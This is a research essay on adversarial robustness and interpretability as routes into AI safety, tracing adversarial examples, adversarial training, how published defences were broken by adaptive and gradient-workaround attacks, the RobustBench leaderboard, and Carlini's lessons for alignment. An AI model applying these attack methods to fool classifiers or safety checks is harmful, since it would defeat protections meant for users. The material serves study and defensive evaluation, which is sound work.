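# Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability as Entry Fields for AI Safety

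## Two research fields and how to judge them as ways into AI safety

Adversarial robustness and interpretability are fields of machine learning research. Researchers in adversarial robustness study inputs that make an AI system go wrong, and try to build systems that such inputs cannot fool. Researchers in interpretability try to explain what happens inside a system when it produces an answer. Both have been entry fields for AI safety, meaning fields through which people first come to work on it. AI safety, in the usual technical sense, is research on finding and avoiding unintended behaviour in AI systems. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the permanent loss of human control.

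Robustness research had public rankings, a narrow mathematical definition of an attack, and funding from the military and industry. Mechanistic interpretability had small groups studying single networks in detail, funders who worried about catastrophe, and colleagues who talked about it openly. These differences may have turned newcomers to interpretability toward catastrophic risk and newcomers to robustness away from it. Testing this takes care, because safety funders also funded robustness work, and because people in a field may have been worried about catastrophe before they joined.

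### What the two fields study

Both fields mostly study neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the program does well on examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that an image-recognition network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched by computer for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The search succeeded on every network they tried. Photographs of a school bus and a fluffy white dog were both labelled "ostrich" after changes that people couldn't see. They called such altered inputs adversarial examples.

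Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial versions correctly, although they looked close to normal. Digits altered to fool one network also caused errors in others, at rates from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair.

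In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defined adversarial changes to an input as small but "intentionally worst-case", and attributed networks' vulnerability to their largely linear behaviour. Many tiny changes to the pixels, all pushing the output in the same direction, add up to a large change in it. The paper also gave a fast method for making adversarial examples, so experiments took little computation. Robustness researchers now usually start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may do. The most common one lets the attacker move an input only a small mathematical distance.

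Interpretability researchers look for ways to turn the numbers inside a neural network into something a person can follow. Anyone can read these numbers, but Toner and Acharya (2022) point out in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, that rows upon rows of them are extremely hard to make sense of. Mechanistic interpretability, the strand most closely tied to AI safety, tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

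Szegedy and colleagues also took up a question of this kind in their 2013 paper on the ostriches, so at that time, at least, the same people could work on both problems in one paper. Earlier researchers had looked for the images that most activate a single unit of a network and inferred from them what the unit responds to, such as round or diagonal strokes. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units picked out equally coherent sets of images, so single units seemed no more meaningful than those combinations.

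### Why people worried about catastrophe took an interest

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Both fields would appeal to someone with that fear. A powerful system might behave well on everything its makers tried and then do something disastrous on an input they never thought of. Robustness researchers study such failures. The system might also behave well while pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. Watching its behaviour would not be enough to detect this, so someone would have to examine its internal workings, as interpretability researchers do.

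Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned such fears into a research agenda for ordinary machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their five problems was robustness to "distributional shift", which means keeping a system from acting badly, and from being confidently wrong, when its inputs differ from its training data. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. A more serious example is an automated agent that wrongly but confidently perceives a power shortage in some region and overloads the grid. They also warned that a safety check that relies on a trained model may fail silently when conditions change.

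"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't quite include adversarial robustness or interpretability in its list of problems. The list does include distributional shift, but that covers inputs that differ by accident. The paper mentions deliberate attacks under "security" and the effort to understand complicated systems under "transparency", both near the end as neighbouring topics. The two fields were still closely linked to the paper's problems, and Chris Olah, one of its two lead authors, later became a central figure in interpretability.

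Amodei and colleagues largely avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought were unnecessary for discussing accidents productively and could lead to imprecise speculation. Toner and Acharya describe the paper as an attempt to convert philosophical concerns into technical problems for AI researchers. This was probably a sound tactic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites interviews that Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in 2022, from which Gates concluded that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. But the technical framing also meant that a student could now do good work on one of the five problems without ever thinking about extinction.

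### Four questions, and the difference between selection and conversion

A field's record as a way into work on catastrophic risk comes down to four questions:

1. Whom did the field bring in, and were they already worried about catastrophe?
2. Did the daily work require thinking about catastrophe?
3. Did funding and careers reward such thinking?
4. Did people and skills later move to catastrophic-risk work?

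Whether a field brings people into AI safety is a separate question from whether it produces skills that are useful there. A researcher who never worries about extinction may still develop an attack method that others use to test a dangerous model.

Counting the people who moved from a field into AI safety is also a poor way to judge the field's effect on them. A field may attract people who already worry about catastrophe (selection), or working in it may make them worry (conversion). Suppose Field A and Field B each take in 200 newcomers, and ten years later 40 from each are working on catastrophic risk. In Field A, those 40 were already worried when they arrived, and nobody else changed their mind. In Field B, no one was worried at the start, and the 40 became worried while working in the field. The counts are the same, but if Field A had never existed, most of its 40 would probably have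 found another way into safety, whereas without Field B, safety might have 40 fewer people.

Even Field B's figure may overstate the field's effect, so it needs a comparison. If 30 of 200 researchers in an unrelated branch of computer science also became worried over the same ten years because AI had become more alarming, Field B would account for only about 10 of its 40. Field A may have had more effect than the example shows, because it could have taught its worried newcomers useful skills or kept them from drifting into other work.

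### The size of the two literatures

Both fields are large, and most people in them have never been involved with catastrophic risk. Using a map of science that groups papers by their citations, Toner and Acharya found three clusters of robustness research with a total of 6,154 papers and two clusters of interpretability research with 5,004. Some papers in each cluster were off topic, and after adjusting for Toner and Acharya's estimates of relevance, the totals are roughly 5,600 and 4,200. One cluster of 4,406 papers dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples, and they wondered whether the prestige of that subject had led researchers to neglect related ones. The interpretability total includes a cluster of 1,483 papers on extracting decision rules from networks, which is different from mechanistic interpretability.

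Those figures were published in February 2022 and are now out of date. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives a newer count, using a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability, 298 on adversarial robustness, and 286 on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Robustness was the largest area in 2020–2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts papers by keyword and covers the broader field of responsible AI, shows the reverse order for 2025, with 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences and 405 on transparency and explainability.

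Definitions account for much of the difference. The language-model count has a separate class for reliability and explanation, and a paper on protecting an ordinary image classifier would most likely be counted there instead of under "safety". In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) made a similar distinction among 69,290 papers, classifying the robustness of narrow models as reliability, and calls such definitions the main design decision in the analysis. The newer figures therefore suggest that less robustness research now looks like safety research to someone who has advanced AI in mind, but they are not evidence that robustness research shrank.

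### What evidence exists

Most of the evidence comes from grants, papers, talks, stated aims and individual careers, and all of it needs careful handling. Grant records show what a funder hoped to get, and acknowledgments show who funded a paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds a verified link to a safety organisation or funder in about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers. Of the philanthropic funders it lists, Open Philanthropy is by far the most frequent, credited in 120 papers. Most of the recent growth came from papers without such a link, and only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 have one. These figures don't show what the researchers believed, and the count doesn't measure relevance to existential risk. Stated aims are better evidence of belief, but researchers write paper introductions for reviewers and grant applications for funders, so they have reasons to play down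 their worry about existential risk in the first and play it up in the second.

Career stories are vivid but come from a skewed sample. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of interviews about how people got into the field, warns of survivorship bias because people who tried and left are missing. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) received answers from about 125 alignment researchers, so the results describe people already in the field at one point in time.

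A study could settle the matter by following comparable groups of newcomers in both fields and asking how worried they were on arrival and again years later, but no such study appears to exist. Tracking researchers over time is feasible. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) follows 4,181 language researchers through their publications, and shows that the share of their papers at specialist language conferences fell from 76–80 percent in the years up to 2020 to 63 percent by 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose. The same method could track robustness researchers who moved into safety, but it would not show why they moved.

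The closest thing to a measure of conversion is a follow-up to interviews in which AI researchers heard and discussed arguments about AI risk. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. Of the researchers, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it led them to do something new at work. Strangely, nobody in that 15 percent had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. The results are self-reported, lack a comparison group, and concern one conversation rather than years in a field. They offer limited evidence that beliefs shift more readily than work does, and that what people say they will do is a weak predictor of what they do.

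### Whether catastrophe is the right yardstick

Some researchers reject the premise that a way into AI safety should lead to work on catastrophic risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on which research counts as AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying safety to existential risk may exclude useful researchers who approach safety from other angles. They add that it can mislead the public about the field and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential risk. On their view, someone who spends a career making medical image classifiers reliable is already doing AI safety.

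Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence is a review of 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, selected from nearly 2,800. The largest group deals with noisy data and outliers, and the next largest with poor monitoring of AI systems, which includes much interpretability work. Few of the papers discuss existential risk directly. But the search terms included "robust", so the review was bound to find many robustness papers. It also left out most preprints and the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The review shows that a large body of safety work owes little to fears of extinction, but it can't show that talk of extinction drove anyone away. That is a claim about people, and testing it would require the same kind of cohort study that nobody has done.

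Others hold the opposite view just as firmly. In the forum discussion around *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, one participant treats preventing AI from killing everyone as the core issue and other concerns, even totalitarianism, as fairly secondary. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh wants to keep low-probability catastrophes "on the radar" while putting measurable risks first. The disagreement is about how probable catastrophe is, and whether methods for fixing today's failures will still work on much stronger systems. If they will, robustness research helps prevent extinction even when the researcher isn't motivated by that risk.

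Silva objects to this standard on different grounds, arguing that whoever defines catastrophe also decides whose suffering counts as one. Of the 2,182 safety papers in that analysis, 8 mention race. Roytburg and Miller report a related criticism, that concern with remote risks draws talent and money away from people whom AI harms now. They also found that 83 percent of co-authorship links are within either safety or ethics, so the two communities have little everyday contact through which either could recruit from the other.

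These objections affect how to interpret a poor score. A field that supplied few people to work on catastrophic risk may still have done good in other ways. Robustness research, for example, could score poorly while making a hospital's software more reliable.

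## The CIFAR-10 robustness leaderboard

For much of the past decade, robustness researchers have competed to raise a percentage score on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats, trucks and frogs. Researchers keep 10,000 of the photographs for testing. Each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. The competition has attracted newcomers, and since 2020 a public leaderboard called RobustBench has ranked defences by their scores.

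### The 8/255 rule

Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In the most common version of the test, the attacker may raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 steps, which is 8/255 of the full range. A value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the values at once and choose each change separately.

This is an Lp threat model, named after the Lp norms, which are different ways to measure the size of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest entry. If δ is the list of changes and ε is the limit, the attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. For CIFAR-10 the usual rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, explains that researchers set such limits low enough for the true label to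 stay the same. The attacker knows everything about the network, including all its internal numbers.

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that many tiny changes can add up. For example, a very simple classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and output "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. An attacker can lower the total by reducing every input with a positive weight by 8/255 and increasing every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by about 0.96. This is enough to change the output for a photograph with a total of 0.9 from "cat" to "dog", though no single change is visible.

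Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the direction of each change were random, the total would typically move by about 0.017, less than a fiftieth as far. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' networks classified images with heavy noise more accurately than images with faint adversarial changes.

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that a network classifies correctly whatever allowed change an attacker makes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because there are too many possible changes to check and no known shortcut. Researchers instead run attacks and count the photographs that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on more photographs. For this reason, many researchers published scores that were much too high.

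### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for the network settings θ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is for a photograph x with correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

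$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change δ to each photograph that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer then adjusts θ to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Earlier researchers had often built defences against particular attacks. But if a trainer could get the worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed attack would work, even one nobody had invented yet.

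Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD, to find a bad δ. PGD computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each input value to raise the loss. It then moves every value a small step in that direction, returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit, and repeats. In adversarial training, the network learns from the altered photographs with their correct labels.

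This might have failed, because the loss has many separate peaks and PGD could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several photographs and found that the peaks it reached were almost equally high. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46 percent of the test photographs correctly under their strongest attack. They publicly challenged others to break the network, and wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach".

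### How published defences failed

Most other defences were later broken. In 2017, the computer security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner were already breaking published defences with stronger attacks or with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none offered a mathematical proof.

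Seven of the nine defenses relied on spoiling the gradient. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set. Four of the seven, tested without adversarial training, fell to 0 percent accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' method, one of the two that did not rely on spoiled gradients, kept 47 percent accuracy.

A defence can look strong because it spoils the gradient that PGD follows. Suppose a defence cleans up each photograph before the network sees it, and the cleaning involves rounding. Rounding has no useful gradient, so PGD stalls even though adversarial examples still exist. Because a cleaned photograph is nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as normal when classifying, but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough for the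 attack to work, given enough steps. Against defences that changed the photograph at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes.

They also listed signs that should make researchers distrust their own results. A one-step attack shouldn't do better than one that takes many steps, and an attacker who can't see inside the network shouldn't do better than one who can. An attack that may change the image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is flawed. These checks matter because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

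### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 it was hard to tell a good defence from a bad one by reading the papers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could misjudge a defence. The people who proposed a defence usually also chose the settings of the attack that tested it, and poor settings made the defence look stronger than it was. Rounding errors sometimes had the same effect. When a network is extremely confident, the usual loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and an attack that relies on the gradient can fail. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant can therefore make it look robust without changing any of its decisions.

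Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress slows, and one of these uses a new loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's classification. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so defenses that obscure gradients don't stop it. The network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

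AutoAttack was run on 49 networks that had no random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and came within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9 to 26.9 percent, and another from 31.4 to 0. The best CIFAR-10 network in the test scored 59.53 percent, about three points less than its paper had reported.

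RobustBench, which followed later that year, made AutoAttack the standard test. To enter, researchers must have a public paper and share the trained network. Croce and colleagues also exclude networks whose gradients are zero, networks that use randomness, and networks that run an optimisation process each time they classify something. Such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. The rule might exclude a good idea, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the leaderboard, but they thought reliable scores mattered more.

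The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the entrants' figures. Its four attacks run in turn, each on the photographs the network still classifies correctly, and the score is the percentage left. Anyone may then submit a stronger attack. If it lowers the score, the lower figure becomes the entry's "best known robust accuracy", which determines its rank. The software also warns if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is one sign of a spoiled gradient. It gave this warning for one network with a reported accuracy of 52.4 percent. AutoAttack had reduced that to 18.5 percent, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.4 percent by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

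The 2021 version of the RobustBench paper shows a top score of 66.56 percent, followed by 65.87 and 64.58. In April 2026 the top score on RobustBench was 73.71 percent. The second-place network scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack alone, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack using a 2018 technique from Athalye and colleagues reduced its score to 73.10. An undefended network, which the site lists for comparison, correctly classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered photographs and 0 percent under attack.

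The best entry from each year shows how progress went:

| Year of entry | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Best known robust accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | yes |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | yes |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | yes |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% | yes |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

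The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' network. Scores rose by almost 22 points in the next two years and then hardly changed until 2023, when researchers began to top the leaderboard by training on tens of millions of computer-generated images. Nothing on the list is newer than 2024.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

About four years after AutoAttack appeared, Carlini told this history to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their makers intend. In the talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he called himself a computer security person and probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment. He said researchers in adversarial machine learning had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. When he looked at the best CIFAR-10 scores in 2020, they seemed to be rising in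 a roughly straight line that would have reached about 90 percent by the time of his talk, but they levelled off instead.

"Levelled off" slightly understates the gains of 2023 and 2024. But even the current top score is 16 points below Carlini's line, and reaching it required 300 million synthetic images.

Carlini also showed how badly a single evaluation could go wrong. A top computer security conference had published a new defence that year, with code that included its own attack. The defended network classified 92 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When he ran the attack on a sample of photographs, accuracy rose to 100 percent. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, so he guessed that this one was going in the wrong direction. He changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5 percent. He admitted that this was a single anecdote and that one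 can always find a bad paper, so he also showed the slow progress of the best work.

Carlini's biggest worry was that image classification should have been the easy case. The goal is exact, because every photograph has a correct label, and the attack is automatic. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," he said. People who look for bugs in ordinary software have no comparable method and must often search by hand. Alignment researchers don't even have an exact goal. Nobody can write a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, so it is hard to say what a defence must achieve or to check whether it works. Carlini expected alignment researchers to repeat his field's mistakes in a worse form.

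His advice was to choose problems that do not contain the adversarial example problem. If a safety method works only when networks are robust to every small change to their inputs, its inventor must first solve a problem that thousands of papers have left open. One way to avoid this might be to limit what inputs a system can receive. That won't always be possible, because some of the failures people fear most must never happen on any input, and ruling those out seems to require the kind of guarantee that robustness researchers couldn't get.

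Carlini thinks of an attack as a way to estimate the worst case, so he was not telling alignment researchers to forget about attackers. If someone trying to make a model deceive its user fails, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. This argument applies to accidents as much as to crime, and it is probably the most useful idea to take from the leaderboard into work on catastrophic risk.

### The leaderboard as a recruiter

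Starting research on adversarial robustness was easy. A student could download a leading network with two lines of code, test a new one with a single command, and see how it compared with everyone else's. By 2021, Croce and colleagues had collected more than 80 networks for download. Small networks needed only modest computing power. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still uses ResNet-18, one of the smaller standard networks, and trains it for 100 passes through the data. Carlini (2018) responded to occasional emails asking how to begin by publishing a reading list, which links to a longer list of every paper on adversarial examples.

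That longer list had passed 1,000 papers by late 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it held 13,697 when it stopped updating in September 2025. The list covers far more than CIFAR-10. Its growth shows that people could publish in this area at a high rate, but not how many of them were new to research or what they cared about.

A newcomer could publish by building a defence or by breaking one. Most of the leaderboard's entries came from papers at leading conferences. In his 2022 slide deck *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that the field couldn't stop publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads". His criticism of the defences also implies that an undergraduate could overturn a published result, which is possible in few research fields. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can break published image defences by themselves,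 treats success as a research-quality result, but notes that such defences are generally thought easier to break than traditional security systems.

The leaderboard also made failure hard to deny. When a defence's score fell from 66.9 to 26.9 percent, good writing couldn't hide that its inventors were wrong. After seeing this happen a few times, a careful student would learn to attack their own work before anyone else did and to suspect results that looked too good. People who test dangerous AI systems need the same habits. In his slides, Carlini names skill at evaluation as the field's real gain, at least among those who try hard.

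But the same ranking rewarded any rise in the score, however small and whatever it meant. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports 50.45 percent under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the strongest published method of its kind, a difference of 46 photographs in a test set of 10,000. Random variation in which photographs are in the test set gives a score near 50 percent a standard error of about half a point, although comparing two methods on the same photographs is more precise than that. The paper's more useful result, which a leaderboard does not record, is a way to stop a low-compute kind of training from collapsing, as it had in half of the runs.

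The leaderboard also doesn't rank defences by how much they reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. RobustBench publishes the defended networks' accuracy on these photographs, but readers have to look elsewhere to learn what an undefended network would have scored. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On unaltered photographs, the defended networks were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary network and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel thinks the size of the loss matters to anyone deciding whether to use a defended network, because a loss of 2 points might be acceptable where a loss of 10 would not.

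Competition also drew people to CIFAR-10. Bunzel counted 186 defended networks in four RobustBench rankings, and more than half of them were in the one for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit. The ranking for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs that is closer to practical use, had 30. A small network was enough to take part, but reaching first place had come to require a lot of computing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the current top entry, found that the leading methods used more computing than their level of robustness required.

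Whether the score meant anything outside the test is a separate dispute. Croce and colleagues warned that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, and according to Carlini's *Making Adversarial ML Practical* (2024), the largest AI models were not adversarially trained against such attacks by 2024. For recruitment, it matters that researchers could do well without settling this question or even asking it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the top-ranked paper, came from a US national laboratory. Its impact statement says that the work has many potential consequences for society and that none needs specific mention. This is close to a stock phrase in machine learning papers, so it reveals little about what the researchers believed, but it does show that they could reach first place without writing about danger.

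People could also have good reasons for the work that were unrelated to catastrophe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists protection against real attackers as one motive. Another is curiosity about why networks that beat people at a task can do worse than an uninformed person after someone slightly alters the input. Someone who joined for either reason could spend years on CIFAR-10 without becoming worried about extinction or having to decide whether it worried them.

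The leaderboard probably did more to train people than to make them worry about advanced AI. No survey of its entrants exists to confirm this, and some may have already had that worry and chosen CIFAR-10 because it was an easy place to practise. Both the good and the bad effects came largely from the exact rule about what an attacker may do. An undergraduate could use the rule to prove a published paper wrong, but a researcher could also make progress by the field's own standard without asking what the rule had to do with harm.

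## The dispute over what small image changes had to do with danger

In 2018, some of the best-known robustness researchers argued that rules like the 8/255 limit had little to do with real attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most defence papers dealt with "abstract, toy games" that had no link to any specific security concern. Four of the five worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, including Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 and 2014 papers that had started much of this research. They criticised only papers that claimed to make systems more secure, and did not object to studying small changes to learn how networks work.

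### Easier ways to attack

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may feed to a system, and looked for a real system that each kind would want to fool:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
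| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam that must still advertise something |
| Anything at all | A fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

The first row is closest to the rule that defence papers used. A less noticeable attack may work for longer before someone stops it, but an attacker who can't make one can use a more visible change or start from a different picture. For example, a pirated boxing match can be shown with its edges missing because viewers don't mind.

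Many defence papers gave the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to stay safe when one is missing. They had similar answers to the other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines, for instance, can buy a clear spray meant to make a number plate unreadable in photographs.

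They also described the "test set attack", which needs no change to the image. The attacker submits ordinary photographs until the network gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier, because they lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. Going by the RobustBench figures, an attacker would need about 19 tries on average to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 network and about 8 to fool Mądry and colleagues' defended one.

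Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper includes his dissent. He argued that attackers care less about the number of errors than about whether errors are easy to find and repeat. He also argued that the amount of ordinary accuracy to give up for a defense should depend on how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. He thought that basic research on tiny image changes might later be useful for security.

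The paper's most telling evidence is a small experiment on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. Nobody had managed to break the network within its limit on how much an image could be changed. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, away from the pen strokes, so that a person could still read every digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0 percent. They also tried drawing a line at a random angle across the digit, which requires no knowledge of the network, and half the time they found an error within six tries.

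The distance limit had become popular for practical reasons. Small changes leave the correct label the same, so nobody has to relabel the altered picture. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant the small-change version in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. The best solutions were networks trained directly on the changes that the test measured, and they didn't seem to carry over. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks*, a forum post about the subject's popularity, adds that the problem fits in one short equation, takes no specialist knowledge of the data, and is fun.

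More realistic rules are hard to write down because no known formula determines whether an altered picture still has the same content. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that some of the best measures of similarity rely on neural networks, the same kind of system being tested. As a stopgap, they suggested training a network on some kinds of alteration and testing it on others left out of training.

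### The bird-or-bicycle challenge

Two months later, another group proposed using human judges instead of a formula. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest in which attackers could submit any picture they liked. Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson, engineers at Google Brain, organised it with Goodfellow, Nicholas Carlini and Chiyuan Zhang, also from Google, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI.

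Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, wanted a system that never makes a confident mistake on any input, though it may abstain when uncertain. They thought such a guarantee would protect against accidents as well as attacks, and gave the example of a self-driving car that confidently classifies the road ahead as clear when someone is there. This goal is much closer to the fears behind AI safety than accuracy on slightly altered photographs is.

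They also calculated that the usual distance limits cover a tiny share of all possible images. For CIFAR-10, the 8/255 limit allows at most 17 of the 256 possible settings for each colour value, so the allowed versions of all 10,000 test photographs make up less than one in 10^3,600 of all possible images. But this figure exaggerates what the limit leaves out, because most of the other images are meaningless noise.

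The task was to tell a bird from a bicycle. People find this easy, and an ordinary network can get every picture in a normal test right. At least three people would check each picture an attacker submitted, and they would reject it if any of them was in doubt. The rules excluded pictures of a bird riding a bicycle and required the bird or bicycle to be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill at least half of the picture.

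Defenders had to publish their code and their trained network. For each picture, the network could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. To stop anyone from winning with a network that always abstained, Brown and colleagues required correct answers on 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures. The network could abstain any number of times on an attacker's pictures. But if all the judges saw a bird and the network confidently answered "bicycle" even once, the defence was broken.

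Brown and colleagues promised a large prize pool but did not specify the amount. Half was for the first defence to survive 90 days after the organisers began offering attackers a small prize for breaking it. The other half was for these prizes to attackers.

Before the main contest, the organisers held a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two altered pixels, and the third shifted and rotated the picture. The organisers knew that a defence could beat fixed attacks without solving the real problem. To prove it, they published a defence a few lines long that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise and hiding how confident the network was.

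The contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the warm-up results. An ordinary network scored 100 percent on unaltered pictures, but 1.6 and 4 percent against the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a network that scored 100 percent on every warm-up test. All these scores exclude the fifth of the pictures on which each network was least confident. The organisers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

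That notice dates from April 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's public record. The code last changed in September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a copy from December 2025, shows no later change. Ecosyste.ms' *unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests* lists questions to the organisers. One person asked in about 2021 whether they had abandoned the contest, and another asked about its status a year or so later. The full contest apparently never began, so nobody could win the main prize.

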